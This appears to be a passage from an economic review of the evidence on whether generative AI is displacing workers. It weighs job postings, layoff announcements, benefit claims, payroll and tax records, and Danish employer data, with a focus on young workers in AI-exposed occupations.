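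One study compared rankings of occupations by AI exposure with ONS counts of online advertisements by occupation and local area. From just before ChatGPT's release to the period after it, new advertisements for an occupation at the 75th percentile of exposure fell by about 14% relative to those for one at the 25th. The fall was significant in all nine models. But more exposed occupations had already seen a larger relative fall between 2019 and the third quarter of 2020, more than a year before the Bank of England began to raise interest rates. In the United States, too, there was a decline before ChatGPT's release.

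Henseke and colleagues then controlled for how easily people could do each job from home, and the fall disappeared. They found a significant increase in postings for exposed occupations, of up to 18%, with seven of the nine models. They found decreases of about 1% with the other two, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The average was an increase of about 10%, which was not statistically significant.

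The results vary so much because remote work and exposure are correlated at 0.82 in these data. Remote work therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variation in exposure (0.82² ≈ 0.67), and the estimate depends on the remaining third, where differences between the models matter most. A researcher who used only one model could have reported a precisely estimated increase or no effect, without knowing that another model would have produced a different result.

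The British evidence does not entirely support the remote-work explanation, however. When Lambert and Schindler analysed countries individually, the United Kingdom was the only one where AI exposure still predicted a lower junior share of hires after they allowed for remote work, and this held only when they compared occupations within regions.

### The comparison that would isolate AI

A fall in postings for programmers shows, at most, that employers are advertising fewer programming jobs, not that they are hiring or employing fewer programmers or using AI instead. The most informative comparison would combine Hosseini and Lichtinger's firm-level approach with Lambert and Schindler's control for remote work, and use firms' own reports of when they adopted AI.

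When firms that have adopted AI post fewer jobs in exposed roles, part of the fall may reflect a general slowdown in hiring for those roles. Suppose postings at these firms fall by 30% for exposed roles and 10% for other roles, a gap of 20 points. At firms in the same industry that offer as much remote work but have not adopted AI, postings fall by 25% and 10%. The general slowdown would then account for 15 of the 20 points, leaving 5 that AI might explain. If AI is the cause, that remaining gap should appear only after each firm adopts AI, whether in 2023 or 2026. This comparison could still understate AI's effect if adopters take customers from the comparison firms.

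Researchers would need hiring records to confirm that employers who advertised less also hired less. One Census Bureau paper, *You're (not) Hired*, finds a sudden drop in the hiring of young workers in AI-exposed industries when ChatGPT appeared, along with signs of earlier shifts. But it relies on exposure scores rather than adoption dates. The University of Warwick's *remote work, not AI, is linked to declining early-career hiring* calls for detailed workplace data on AI adoption for the same reason.

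Without such data, the confusion of 2022 could return. In October 2026, Berger expected several more increases in US interest rates. If they happen, postings for exposed occupations may well fall faster than other postings again, and this time many more employers will be using AI.

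## Can layoff announcements and benefit claims show that AI is costing jobs?

Employers often announce layoffs publicly or file a legal notice, and some of the people laid off then claim unemployment benefits. Most headlines about AI layoffs come from one private count of the announcements, in which 142,393 US job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 are attributed to AI. Benefit claims count people who have actually lost work. California's claims, which the state sorts by AI exposure, show no general surge.

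### How Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts job cuts

Employers pay Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm, to help the people they lay off find new work. Each month the firm adds up the job cuts that US-based employers have announced and sorts them by industry, state and reason. CME Group (2026), a financial exchange operator that explains the series to traders, describes the count as based on mass-layoff data from state labour departments. Employers supply the reasons, and Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) notes that they are not an independent measure of what drove each cut.

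The published totals suggest that the firm files each cut under a single reason. Suppose a bank announces 1,000 cuts, 700 because lending has slowed and 300 because AI now handles routine paperwork. The firm would count all 1,000 as AI cuts if the bank's statement emphasised AI, and none if it emphasised the economy.

The figures for 2025 come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2025). Taborda's *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated* (2025) summarises the monthly reports, including the one for March 2026, and the May figures come from CME Group. The AI figures for November 2026 come from *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) on CFi.CN, a Chinese financial news site, and the totals come from Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026). The August to October row is calculated by subtraction.

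| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–November 2025 | 54,694 | 1,170,821 | 4.7% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| August–October 2026 | 8,688 | 140,156 | 6% |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |

AI's share of announced cuts more than quadrupled between the two years, but the number of AI cuts rose only 2.6-fold. The rest of the increase in share came from a fall in other cuts. In 2025 employers attributed 293,753 cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce, and those cuts had mostly ended by 2026. If cuts for all other reasons had stayed at their 2025 level, AI's share would have reached about 11%.

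The monthly figures also swing too much to track a technology that firms are adopting steadily. Revell (2026), in *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month*, reported that AI was the leading reason given for US job cuts for three months in a row in spring 2026. The number of cuts attributed to AI then fell almost to zero. The November figure was more than 16 times October's, although the share of firms using AI rose by only about one percentage point that autumn. Most of these swings probably depend on when a handful of large companies announce layoffs and how they word the announcements.

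### Why an announced cut is not a lost job

Employers laid off or discharged 1.567 million people in October 2026, according to official JOLTS results reported by Carter (2026) in *Job Market*. If all 20,992 of November's AI cuts had taken effect in a single month, they would have made up about 1.3% of a total that size. May's record figure would have made up 2.5%. The official total includes people dismissed for poor work and temporary staff whose jobs ended, so AI's share of permanent office layoffs could be considerably higher. Still, Challenger's count can rise by 71% in a month, as it did in November, without noticeably changing the official total.

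Many announced cuts also happen much later, and some never happen. The consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said in November that it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest total since at least 2012, and cuts in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 a year earlier to 15,790. Procter & Gamble's plan therefore probably accounts for much of the national increase. If all of the industry's cuts were attributed to AI, other industries would account for only about 4,200 of November's AI cuts.

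Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts announcements by US-based employers. When a company with factories in many countries, such as Procter & Gamble, announces a worldwide plan, the US total may include foreign jobs unless the company says where the cuts will be.

CME Group adds that the count does not separate layoffs from attrition. A company that announces 1,000 cuts may lay off 400 people and leave 600 posts empty as staff quit or retire. But the count also leaves out jobs that employers cut in small batches over a long period.

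The series also isn't adjusted for the time of year. According to Taborda, employers announced 108,435 cuts in January 2026, the most for any January since 2009, and fewer than half as many in February. Employers tend to announce plans early in the year, so a fair comparison is with the same month in earlier years.

Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) appeared a day after the Challenger report, so readers could easily have linked the job losses to the announced layoffs. But payroll jobs are a net figure, which can fall because firms hired fewer people, and a plan that runs to 2030 could hardly have reduced November's payrolls. Unemployment fell to 4% in the same month.

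### Do employers give the real reason?

Brookings noted that employers may find it more flattering to blame AI than to admit they over-hired. Elena Magrini, an economist at Lightcast, told Human Resources Director that claims of AI replacing workers on a large scale do not match the labour data. Job openings data support her, at least for the autumn. Irwin (2026) reports in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* that finance and professional services, two of the industries most exposed to AI, led a jump in openings in October 2026 while the national layoff rate held steady. Firms' answers to the New York Fed's surveys also point to few AI layoffs, and firms have less reason to impress investors there.

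This evidence suggests that AI layoffs are rare across the economy, but it cannot show that a particular company is exaggerating AI's role. A more useful test is whether the company's announcement specifies the work that AI will take over. Magrini argues that AI projects fail when firms start from the technology rather than a specific business problem, and Human Resources Director concludes that a plan that doesn't specify which work will change looks much like ordinary cost cutting.

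By that test, some of November's announcements look more credible than the spring's. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said that consumer products makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI and were "tying AI and automation to long-term plans", according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). But "automation" can also mean conventional robots and software. These could replace workers in Procter & Gamble's product-supply jobs, which are largely in manufacturing and logistics, without any of the generative AI that the surveys ask about.

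Employers also have reasons not to mention AI. Many workers fear losing their jobs to it, and blaming AI for layoffs can lead the remaining staff to expect more. "Restructuring" is a safer explanation, and it was the most common reason employers gave in November 2025, with 20,217 job cuts.

Two careful people could count AI layoffs from the same announcements and get very different totals. Hartley and colleagues list Verizon and Amazon among the large companies that have cited AI as a reason for layoffs since 2025. Telecommunications companies announced 15,139 cuts in November 2025, mostly at Verizon, yet cuts attributed to AI across all industries totaled only 6,280 that month. Challenger, Gray & Christmas must therefore have put most of the Verizon cuts in other categories. Taborda describes Amazon's 16,000 cuts in January 2026 as a restructuring of its layers of management.

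### Legal notices and disclosure rules

The WARN Act generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to file layoff notices 60 days ahead. Unlike a press statement, a notice gives the workplace, the number of workers and the date. For example, *List of companies laying off employees in December* (Blake, 2026) reports that Dreyer's Grand Ice Cream planned to lay off 1,543 workers in California on 19 December and 803 in Maryland the next day.

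Notices can give a local job centre two months' warning, but they cover few layoffs. Blake counted just over 4,000 workers due to lose their jobs in December, using notices collected by the website WARNTracker. Even if that list missed nine in ten workers covered by a notice, the total would be under 3% of the layoffs in a typical month.

The federal rules do not require employers to say whether AI was the cause. In March 2025, New York added a question to its own form asking whether technological innovation or automation had contributed to the layoffs. None of the employers that filed in the first few months said yes. Either AI had not caused any of those layoffs or employers did not want to put it on an official form, and we cannot tell which from the answers alone.

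In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would require large companies and federal agencies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Department of Labor every quarter. The reports would cover both layoffs and positions that employers chose not to fill because of AI, which would help measure the attrition that every existing source misses. But managers would still have to judge what their headcount would have been without AI, and a firm that feared bad publicity or new obligations could report zero, as New York's employers did. A rule requiring firms to report when they introduced AI, and for which tasks, would give researchers facts to compare with the firms' payrolls.

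### California's benefit claims

Unemployment insurance claims avoid the problem of motive because they don't rely on employers to say whether AI caused a layoff. Californians who file a claim choose the occupation of their last job from a menu. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) scored each occupation's exposure to AI in two ways, using the potential exposure measure developed by Eloundou and colleagues and a measure based on how often people use Claude for the occupation's tasks. They then counted the claims from people in high-exposure occupations, defined as the top quarter of scores, which includes customer service representatives and software developers.

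People from high-exposure occupations filed 30.3% of benefit claims in 2023–2025, compared with 27.8% in 2017–2019. Hyman and colleagues found that the increase was not statistically significant, and monthly claims from the high-, middle- and low-exposure groups moved roughly in parallel before and after ChatGPT's release. The rise of 2.5 percentage points would amount to about 4,000 extra claims a month at current volumes. Some of it may reflect growth in the number of people working in exposed occupations, since the share of claims is not adjusted for that.

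The occupations on the menu are also broad. One code covers bookkeepers, whose potential exposure is 0.80, and stock clerks, whose potential exposure is 0.18. Hyman and colleagues give everyone who picks it the employment-weighted average of 0.53. The threshold for high exposure is 0.49, so a laid-off stock clerk who picks this code counts as highly exposed to AI. Such errors would usually make a real difference between the groups look smaller.

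Some groups did file more claims. Among people with a bachelor's degree in high-exposure jobs, monthly claims rose from about 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, and were still about 16,000 in May 2026. Claims from high-exposure jobs also rose by more than 50% in the San Francisco Bay Area, and they stayed high in information and professional services across the state.

To measure these differences, Hyman and colleagues set each group's claims to 100 in November 2022 and calculated, for every later month:

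gap = claims index of the group of interest − claims index of the comparison group

The most persuasive comparison is between high-exposure workers in the Bay Area and those elsewhere in California. The two groups' claims followed similar paths before ChatGPT's release, and the Bay Area's stayed higher afterwards. But with only one figure per group each month, the method cannot produce standard errors, so it is unclear how often a gap that large would arise by chance. In the comparison of high- and low-exposure graduates, the two groups were already diverging before the release.

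The timing fits a slump in technology jobs at least as well as it fits AI. Claims from graduates in jobs exposed to AI peaked eight months after ChatGPT appeared, when few firms had adopted it, then fell by about a quarter while AI improved and spread. In the Bay Area, the average exposure score of people filing claims began rising several months before ChatGPT's release. Frank and colleagues found the same early rise in national benefit records. Hyman and colleagues reply that pandemic-era causes cannot easily explain why claims were still high in 2026. That is a fair point, but high interest rates and slow hiring lasted well beyond the pandemic, and the researchers describe the pattern as an early signal, not proof that AI caused it.

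### How large a layoff would the tracker notice?

Hyman and colleagues checked whether their method could detect AI layoffs by studying six large employers that had announced "AI-driven" cuts between March 2024 and April 2025. They took the planned layoff dates from WARN notices and tracked benefit claims by those employers' former staff. Workers filed around 100 claims a week before the layoffs, then claims jumped in the week they took place. Most of the increase came from people in high-exposure jobs. About 58% of the affected workers filed within ten weeks.

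This shows that claims respond quickly to mass layoffs, including layoffs of well-paid office workers, who some people assumed would not file. But it does not show that the tracker can distinguish layoffs caused by AI from other layoffs. The researchers chose the employers partly on the basis of what those companies had said, which has the same weakness as Challenger's reasons. Technology companies also employ many people in exposed occupations, so a layoff caused by falling sales would produce a similar spike.

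Single layoffs are too small to stand out in statewide claims. In the latest figures from California Policy Lab's *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)* (2026), people in high-exposure jobs filed about 49,800 claims a month, averaged over three months. If 58% of laid-off workers file, a layoff of 2,000 people adds about 1,160 claims, which raises one month's total by about 2% and the three-month average by less than 1%. The average often fluctuates by more than that. A 5% rise would take about 4,300 extra layoffs from exposed jobs every month for three months.

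Seasonal adjustment can reverse the direction of a change. In September 2026 the unadjusted average of high-exposure claims fell by 4.4%, but the adjusted average rose modestly. In October the adjusted average fell by 1.3%. The California Policy Lab published the October figures on 12 November, so the tracker can show a large wave of layoffs within weeks of the claims.

The weekly national claims figures come out even sooner, but they don't break claims down by occupation, so a fall in claims from builders could hide a rise in claims from programmers. Fortune reports that new claims have stayed within a fairly stable range over the past year. This is good evidence against a sudden national wave of AI layoffs, but weak evidence about slower or narrower job losses.

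### The people who never file

Steady benefit claims do not rule out a weakening job market. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* found that claims in 2026 did not rise with the unemployment rate. Nearly 75% of unemployed people did not apply for benefits in 2022, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Fortune cites. Some had quit or had never held a job, and others didn't know they could claim or expected to find work quickly. California also caps benefits at $450 a week, so a programmer who earned $3,000 a week has less reason to apply than a cashier.

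The self-employed are also missing from these records, and AI may affect them early because a client can stop buying their work without laying anyone off. A freelance translator who loses half her commissions usually can't claim unemployment benefits.

The most important group missing from benefit claims is new graduates, since few have worked long enough to claim. For that reason, although claims from workers in jobs highly exposed to AI have not risen disproportionately among younger people, Hyman and colleagues do not treat this as evidence that young workers are safe. The tracker's chart leaves out claimants aged 16 to 25 because there are too few to give a reliable trend. If employers are using AI to avoid hiring beginners, payroll records are more likely to show it.

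## What have payroll and tax records shown about young workers in AI-exposed jobs?

The best-known payroll evidence on young workers comes from ADP, which runs payroll for US employers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, found that by June 2026 workers aged 22 to 25 held 19% fewer jobs in AI-exposed occupations than they would have if those jobs had grown as fast as other jobs held by people their age. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. US tax records show a similar pattern, but they also show gaps of about the same size after the recessions of 2001 and 2008. In Denmark, the pattern is no stronger at employers known to encourage AI use.

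### What the ADP sample covers

ADP processes pay for firms with more than 26 million US workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues kept only the firms that appear in its records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, which left between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers a month. Using this fixed set of firms, called a balanced panel, avoids counting a company's switch to ADP as new hiring, but it leaves out every firm that opened or closed in those years.

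From November 2022 to June 2026, employment rose by 6.3% in the balanced panel, which includes only firms present throughout the sample period. It fell by 3.7% when firms could enter and leave the ADP sample, and rose by 3.1% in the official payroll survey. The economists found much the same pattern among young workers in both ADP samples. The balanced panel has few firms with under ten employees, too many manufacturers and wholesalers, and too few shops and restaurants.

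The economists ranked occupations by the middle version of the exposure score from Eloundou and colleagues and split them into five groups. The least exposed group includes cleaners and construction labourers. The 2025 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* gives software developers and customer service representatives as examples of the most exposed. In the nearly identical sample described in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), the least exposed group had 6.4% of workers in November 2022, while the two most exposed groups together had 66%. Those two groups are so large partly because ADP's clients employ a larger share of their workers in such occupations than US firms in general do.

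ADP has no job title for roughly 30% of the workers. Where it can, the research team fills the gap with the title the same person held earlier or, failing that, later. With this method, which the team prefers, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group was 12% below its November 2022 level by June 2026. The decline was 7% when the team used only earlier titles and 8% when it left the gaps unfilled.

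### How an 11% fall becomes a 19% gap

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. If each set of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89 and the other set 110:

shortfall = 1 − (89 ÷ 110) = 19%

For every 100 jobs that young workers held in AI-exposed occupations, 11 disappeared, and another 10 would have been added if those occupations had grown like the rest. The 19% gap includes both, so it would be wrong to say that AI-exposed occupations lost 19% of their young workers, even if AI had caused the whole gap.

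The gap also overstates the loss if displaced graduates move into less exposed jobs. Total employment of the age group avoids this problem. The exposed occupations had about 57% of the group's jobs at the start, so their decline lowered the total by about 6 points, and growth in other occupations added back about 4. Overall, employment of young workers fell 1.9%, while employment in every older age group grew, by up to 11%. But the total also reflects everything else that made hiring hard for young people.

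Young workers are too small a group to change the overall figures much. They made up 7.4% of the dashboard sample in November 2022, and 57% of them worked in exposed occupations, where employment growth was 21 points slower. Multiplying these figures gives a shortfall of about 0.9% of all jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job losses. Employment across all ages in the most exposed group still grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

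The gap has widened, but by less than the paper's headline figures suggest. Earlier versions reported a relative decline of 13% with data to July 2025 and 16% with data to September 2025. Both estimates allowed for changes affecting whole firms, which the new figure does not. By the new measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026.

### Fewer hires, and a link to automation

Young workers' employment fell behind in AI-exposed occupations because their hiring rates fell further there than in other occupations. Departures cannot explain the gap, because young workers became less likely to leave their jobs after 2022, and this drop was at least as large in exposed occupations as in others. A Federal Reserve analysis, *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, also attributes the decline mainly to fewer people moving straight from outside the workforce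 into a job, not to layoffs.

A weak job market could cause some of the drop in young workers' employment in AI-exposed jobs, even without AI. Exposed occupations often require a degree, so more of their workers start at 22 or later. A general slowdown in hiring would therefore reduce the number of 22- to 25-year-olds in these occupations faster than in those that people enter at 18. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they found a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, and another among 18- to 21-year-olds, although the numbers for that group are small and volatile.

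Their most specific evidence for AI comes from how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts conversations into those where the user hands over the task and those where the user works on it with the model. The economists treated the first kind as automation and the second as complementary use, and estimated for each age group:

change in employment = a × automation + b × complementary use + c × overall use

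Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10% weaker in occupations that scored one standard deviation higher on automation, while complementary use made no significant difference. The automation effect shrank with age and was close to zero for workers over 40. Among workers aged 41 to 49, complementary use was associated with about 2% stronger growth. The results changed little when later releases replaced the March 2025 usage data.

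Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this combination, so it counts in favour of AI as the explanation. It is still a correlation based on data from one company's customers. The tasks that people hand over completely to Claude may also be the easiest for employers to send abroad or give to ordinary software.

Base salaries followed similar paths in exposed and other jobs, and young recruits' starting pay showed no clear relationship with exposure. The records omit bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed occupations, so they could have missed some changes in pay.

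### Do other explanations remove the gap?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested rival explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in some respect other than AI exposure. The figures below show how many percentage points employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed group lagged behind that in the least exposed group from November 2022 to June 2026.

| Held constant | Firms present since 2018 | Firms present since 2021 |
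|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Share of job adverts offering remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Interest rates make almost no difference to the gap. In these data, the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as those in construction, tend to be less exposed to AI. But the sensitivity scores come from rate changes before 2020 and mainly reflect industries that make goods, so they may miss the damage that the 2022 increases did to software and finance. In an earlier reply to critics, Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) acknowledged that the scores also ignore workers' ages. The timing may be better evidence against the interest-rate explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall.

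Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work removed most of the apparent effect of AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues copied that method as closely as they could with ADP payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a smaller share of young recruits. They suspect the results differ because Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and job adverts. The two teams also defined junior workers differently, with Brynjolfsson and colleagues using age and Lambert and Schindler using the seniority of the role. The gap for young workers between more and less exposed occupations appears even in jobs that people cannot do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, although few of these jobs are among the most exposed.

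Leaving out computer occupations barely changed the estimated gap, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. This weakens the argument that the 2022 change in the tax treatment of research costs caused the decline, since that change fell mostly on software employers.

Employment of young people in the most exposed group fell by about 19% in the states that use Claude most relative to their labour forces, and by less elsewhere. It fell by 21% in the West and 7% in the South. One would expect this pattern if AI were responsible, but the West also has a large technology industry that over-hired during the pandemic. ADP anonymises the firms in its records, so the economists could not check which ones use AI.

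### The four cautions

Education is the alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out. Controlling for the share of graduates halves the estimate in one sample and cuts it by more than two-thirds in the other, where it is no longer statistically significant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that the control may remove part of AI's effect, because AI is good at the written, formal knowledge that degrees teach. It may also remove the effect of something else that hurt recent graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. These effects can't be separated in the data because no occupation in the least exposed group has more than 35% graduates. The economists therefore treat the estimates with and without the control as the two ends of a range.

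A second caution is that young workers in exposed occupations were already losing ground before ChatGPT. They gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic, by mid-2020, but had lost all of that by November 2022, and they lost another 17 or so by June 2026. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that a mere return to normal would have stopped in late 2022. That is a fair argument, but exposed workers lost about 5 points a year both in the two and a half years before ChatGPT's release and afterwards, which AI alone does not easily explain. AI could have started to drive the decline just as the return to normal ended, or a slower change that began in 2020 could have continued throughout.

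A third problem is that national surveys show a smaller gap. In the American Community Survey, a large annual survey by the Census Bureau, employment growth from 2022 to 2024 differed by 2.2 points between the most and least exposed young workers, with a confidence interval that includes zero. The ADP figure for the same period is 13.2 points. The two sources are close in professional services, information and finance (21 points in the survey, 23 in ADP). They differ most in education, health and public administration, where employment of exposed young workers grew 25 points faster than that of unexposed ones in the survey but 7 points slower in ADP.

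Part of that difference may come from the Census Bureau's new method of estimating immigration, which changed the survey's weights in 2024. Counting respondents without weights raises the survey gap to 4.7 points. Hospitals, schools and public bodies outside the ADP sample may also have hired some of the young people whom ADP's clients did not. If so, the payroll data include the fall in young people's employment at ADP's clients but omit the jobs they found elsewhere.

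Finally, the result is sensitive to controls for each firm's hiring. A software company that freezes recruitment because sales have fallen loses young staff in exposed occupations even if AI plays no part. Comparing exposed and less exposed jobs within the same firm and month removes that effect. With this control, the estimates still point to a decline for young workers, but their precision depends on which firms are included, and they changed more than the raw figures did when the team improved its matching of occupations. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept that this leaves open how much of the decline AI caused and how far the ADP results apply to the whole economy.

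### What the tax records add

Tax records avoid a problem with ADP's payroll data, which cover only employers that use ADP. *You're (not) Hired*, by the Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker, studies workers aged 22 to 24 using the Quarterly Workforce Indicators (QWI), which are built from tax records.

QWI does not record occupations, so Tucker compared industries within states. In the fifth of state-industry combinations most exposed to AI, employment of young workers fell by 12%, after statistical adjustment, over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. The pattern appears in most sectors, so it does not come only from a few technology industries. But industry is a crude guide to exposure, because a receptionist at a software company counts as highly exposed while a programmer at a supermarket chain may not.

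Tucker found that the sudden drop in young recruits when ChatGPT appeared caused most of the later fall in employment. The hiring rate, which divides recruits by existing staff, had largely recovered by early 2025, but this rate can recover while the number of recruits stays lower. Suppose an industry employed 1,000 young people and hired 100 each quarter. If it now employs 880 and hires 88, the rate is back at 10%, but 12 fewer young people get a job each quarter.

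Tucker estimated that unexpected interest rate changes up to 2023 could account for at most a quarter of young workers' relative employment decline through mid-2025, which would be about 3 points of the 12%. The estimate is based on how employment in each group of industries responded to such changes. The most exposed industries were not unusually sensitive to rates, and the rate changes did not explain why hiring fell so fast. The method could miss the effect of rate increases that employers expected.

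The speed of the drop is hard to attribute to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet note that early models were unreliable and that OpenAI did not launch ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with data protections for companies, until August 2023. Few employers can have replaced beginners with chatbots in the first months. The Harvard economist David Deming, interviewed for OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), dates the start of the fall in junior hiring to about six months before ChatGPT's release. Tucker's results also contain some evidence of shifts around the start of the pandemic, possibly because of remote work and rising education levels. Even so, the number of young recruits replacing leavers fell abruptly when ChatGPT was released, compared with older workers in the same industries.

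### The same gap after two recessions

If something other than AI can open a gap this large, the size of the gap says little about AI. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, looked for earlier gaps in QWI using a triple difference, as Hosseini and Lichtinger did, but with industries in place of firms. They subtracted the gap among older workers from the gap among young ones, so that anything hitting exposed industries at every age cancels out:

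triple difference = (young exposed − young other) − (older exposed − older other)

Each term is a change in log employment, which is close to a percentage change when small. The young workers are aged 22 to 24 and the older ones 35 to 44. The figures cover the 21 states with records throughout the 2001 episode.

| | 2000 to early 2004 | 2007 to early 2011 | 2021–22 to late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
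| Young, exposed | −0.108 | −0.259 | −0.143 |
| Young, other | +0.062 | −0.090 | +0.082 |
| Older, exposed | −0.068 | −0.077 | +0.023 |
| Older, other | −0.065 | −0.101 | +0.069 |
| Triple difference | −0.168 | −0.193 | −0.178 |

In the latest period, young workers in AI-exposed industries fell behind other young workers by 0.225 log points. Older workers in those industries fell behind other older workers by 0.047. The difference between the two gaps is 0.178 log points, a relative decline of about 16% for young workers. The same measure was 0.168 after the 2001 recession and 0.193 after the 2008–09 recession. The margins of error are several times larger than the differences among these three figures.

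Nobody had generative AI in 2004 or 2011, so a gap of this size can open without it. Beginners seem to be hurt most whenever employers in these industries cut back. AI could still be the cause this time, since similar gaps can have different causes. But researchers cannot identify the cause from the gap alone, so evidence on which firms use AI is more useful than another estimate of the gap's size.

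Unusually, the recent gap opened without a recession. Meng and Chen repeated the calculation for 30 three-year windows between 2004 and 2019 that avoided the 2007–09 recession. Nearly all the results fell between −0.084 and +0.083, and in the typical window young workers in exposed industries gained ground. AI is one possible explanation for a recession-sized gap in a growing economy. Another is the slump in hiring since 2022, which affects people who do not yet have a job much as a recession would.

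Meng and Chen also shuffled the exposure labels at random among industries to see how often chance would produce a gap as large as the one they found. It did so in about 0.2% of shuffles across the whole economy, but in 12% of shuffles restricted to industries in the same broad sector. The gap may therefore reflect differences between sectors more than AI exposure itself. They chose these tests after seeing their main results, so the tests are exploratory.

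Studies can disagree about whether hiring or departures matter more because they count short stays differently. A student who joins a firm in February and leaves in March counts as one hire and one departure but never appears on the staff list at the end of a quarter. If researchers count every hire, hiring accounts for about a fifth of the recent relative loss and departures for the rest. If they count only hires who are still there at the end of the quarter, hiring accounts for more than 60% of the same net loss.

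### Danish employers that encourage AI

The exposure studies compare jobs by how much AI might affect them, while *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) compares employers that had adopted AI with employers that had not. With help from Statistics Denmark, the researchers surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. The workers were in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, accountants, office clerks and teachers. The researchers then linked the answers to official registers that record every Danish employee's monthly pay, hours and occupation.

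About 43% of the workers' employers encouraged the use of AI chatbots, 21% allowed it and 6% banned it. Firms' size, age, productivity and other characteristics explained only about 1% of the differences in encouragement within an occupation. In other words, similar firms had taken different paths, which makes a comparison between them more convincing. Humlum and Vestergaard calculated:

effect = change at workplaces that encourage AI − change at other workplaces

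A study of Denmark measured each change from November 2022 and compared workplaces that employed people in the same surveyed occupation. Denmark had the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as the United States, but the decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged AI use. Those workplaces also hired and lost staff at the same rates as the others, even when the employer had bought its own chatbot and trained people to use it. A separate comparison of workers who did and did not use chatbots ruled out average effects on earnings or hours of more than 2%.

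The method could detect changes. Chatbot users were more likely to have switched occupation, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. But too few people switched to raise average earnings.

This is the best direct evidence against AI as the cause, though it has three limits. One is that workers in the comparison workplaces also used AI. Where the employer did nothing to promote chatbots, 41% of workers had used one at work and 7% used one daily, compared with 93% and 28% where the employer encouraged chatbots, supplied them and gave training. If AI use by itself reduces hiring, comparing heavy with light use would understate the effect.

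The comparison would also show no effect if every employer had cut graduate recruitment in expectation of what AI would soon do. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge this, but answer that the 11 occupations have kept a steady share of about 20% of all hours and earnings, and that almost no non-users think chatbots have affected their pay. Both findings cover workers of all ages, so they would not rule out a general cut in recruitment of beginners. The registers they used end in December 2024, before the newer AI systems that can finish long tasks alone.

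The Danish finding also conflicts with the résumé study by Hosseini and Lichtinger, in which US firms that adopted AI cut junior hiring. Hosseini and Lichtinger identified adopters from job adverts for AI specialists, and Humlum and Vestergaard doubt that such adverts capture the use of ordinary chatbots. Both results could be true if firms that build AI into their operations behave differently from firms that tell staff to try a chatbot.

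Two other European studies, summarised by Meng and Chen, also support a cautious reading. French records of permanent contracts show that young people in highly exposed jobs have been less likely to be hired and less likely to have a contract terminated, which matches the American pattern of fewer entrants and few dismissals. In Sweden, where the law favours longer-serving staff when firms cut jobs, researchers warn that job losses concentrated among the young do not prove that technology caused them.

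### When could anyone have known?

The records caught the change at very different times, and researchers then took a year or more to report it.

| Records | When the change appears in the data | Study and date |
|---|---|---|
| QWI | Fewer young recruits from around the turn of 2023 | *You’re (not) Hired*, May 2026 |
| ADP payrolls | Exposed jobs held by 22- to 25-year-olds shrinking year on year from October 2023 | Brynjolfsson and colleagues, August 2025 |
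| CPS household survey | A clear gap only in the period from July 2025 to September 2026 | Meng and Chen, November 2026 |

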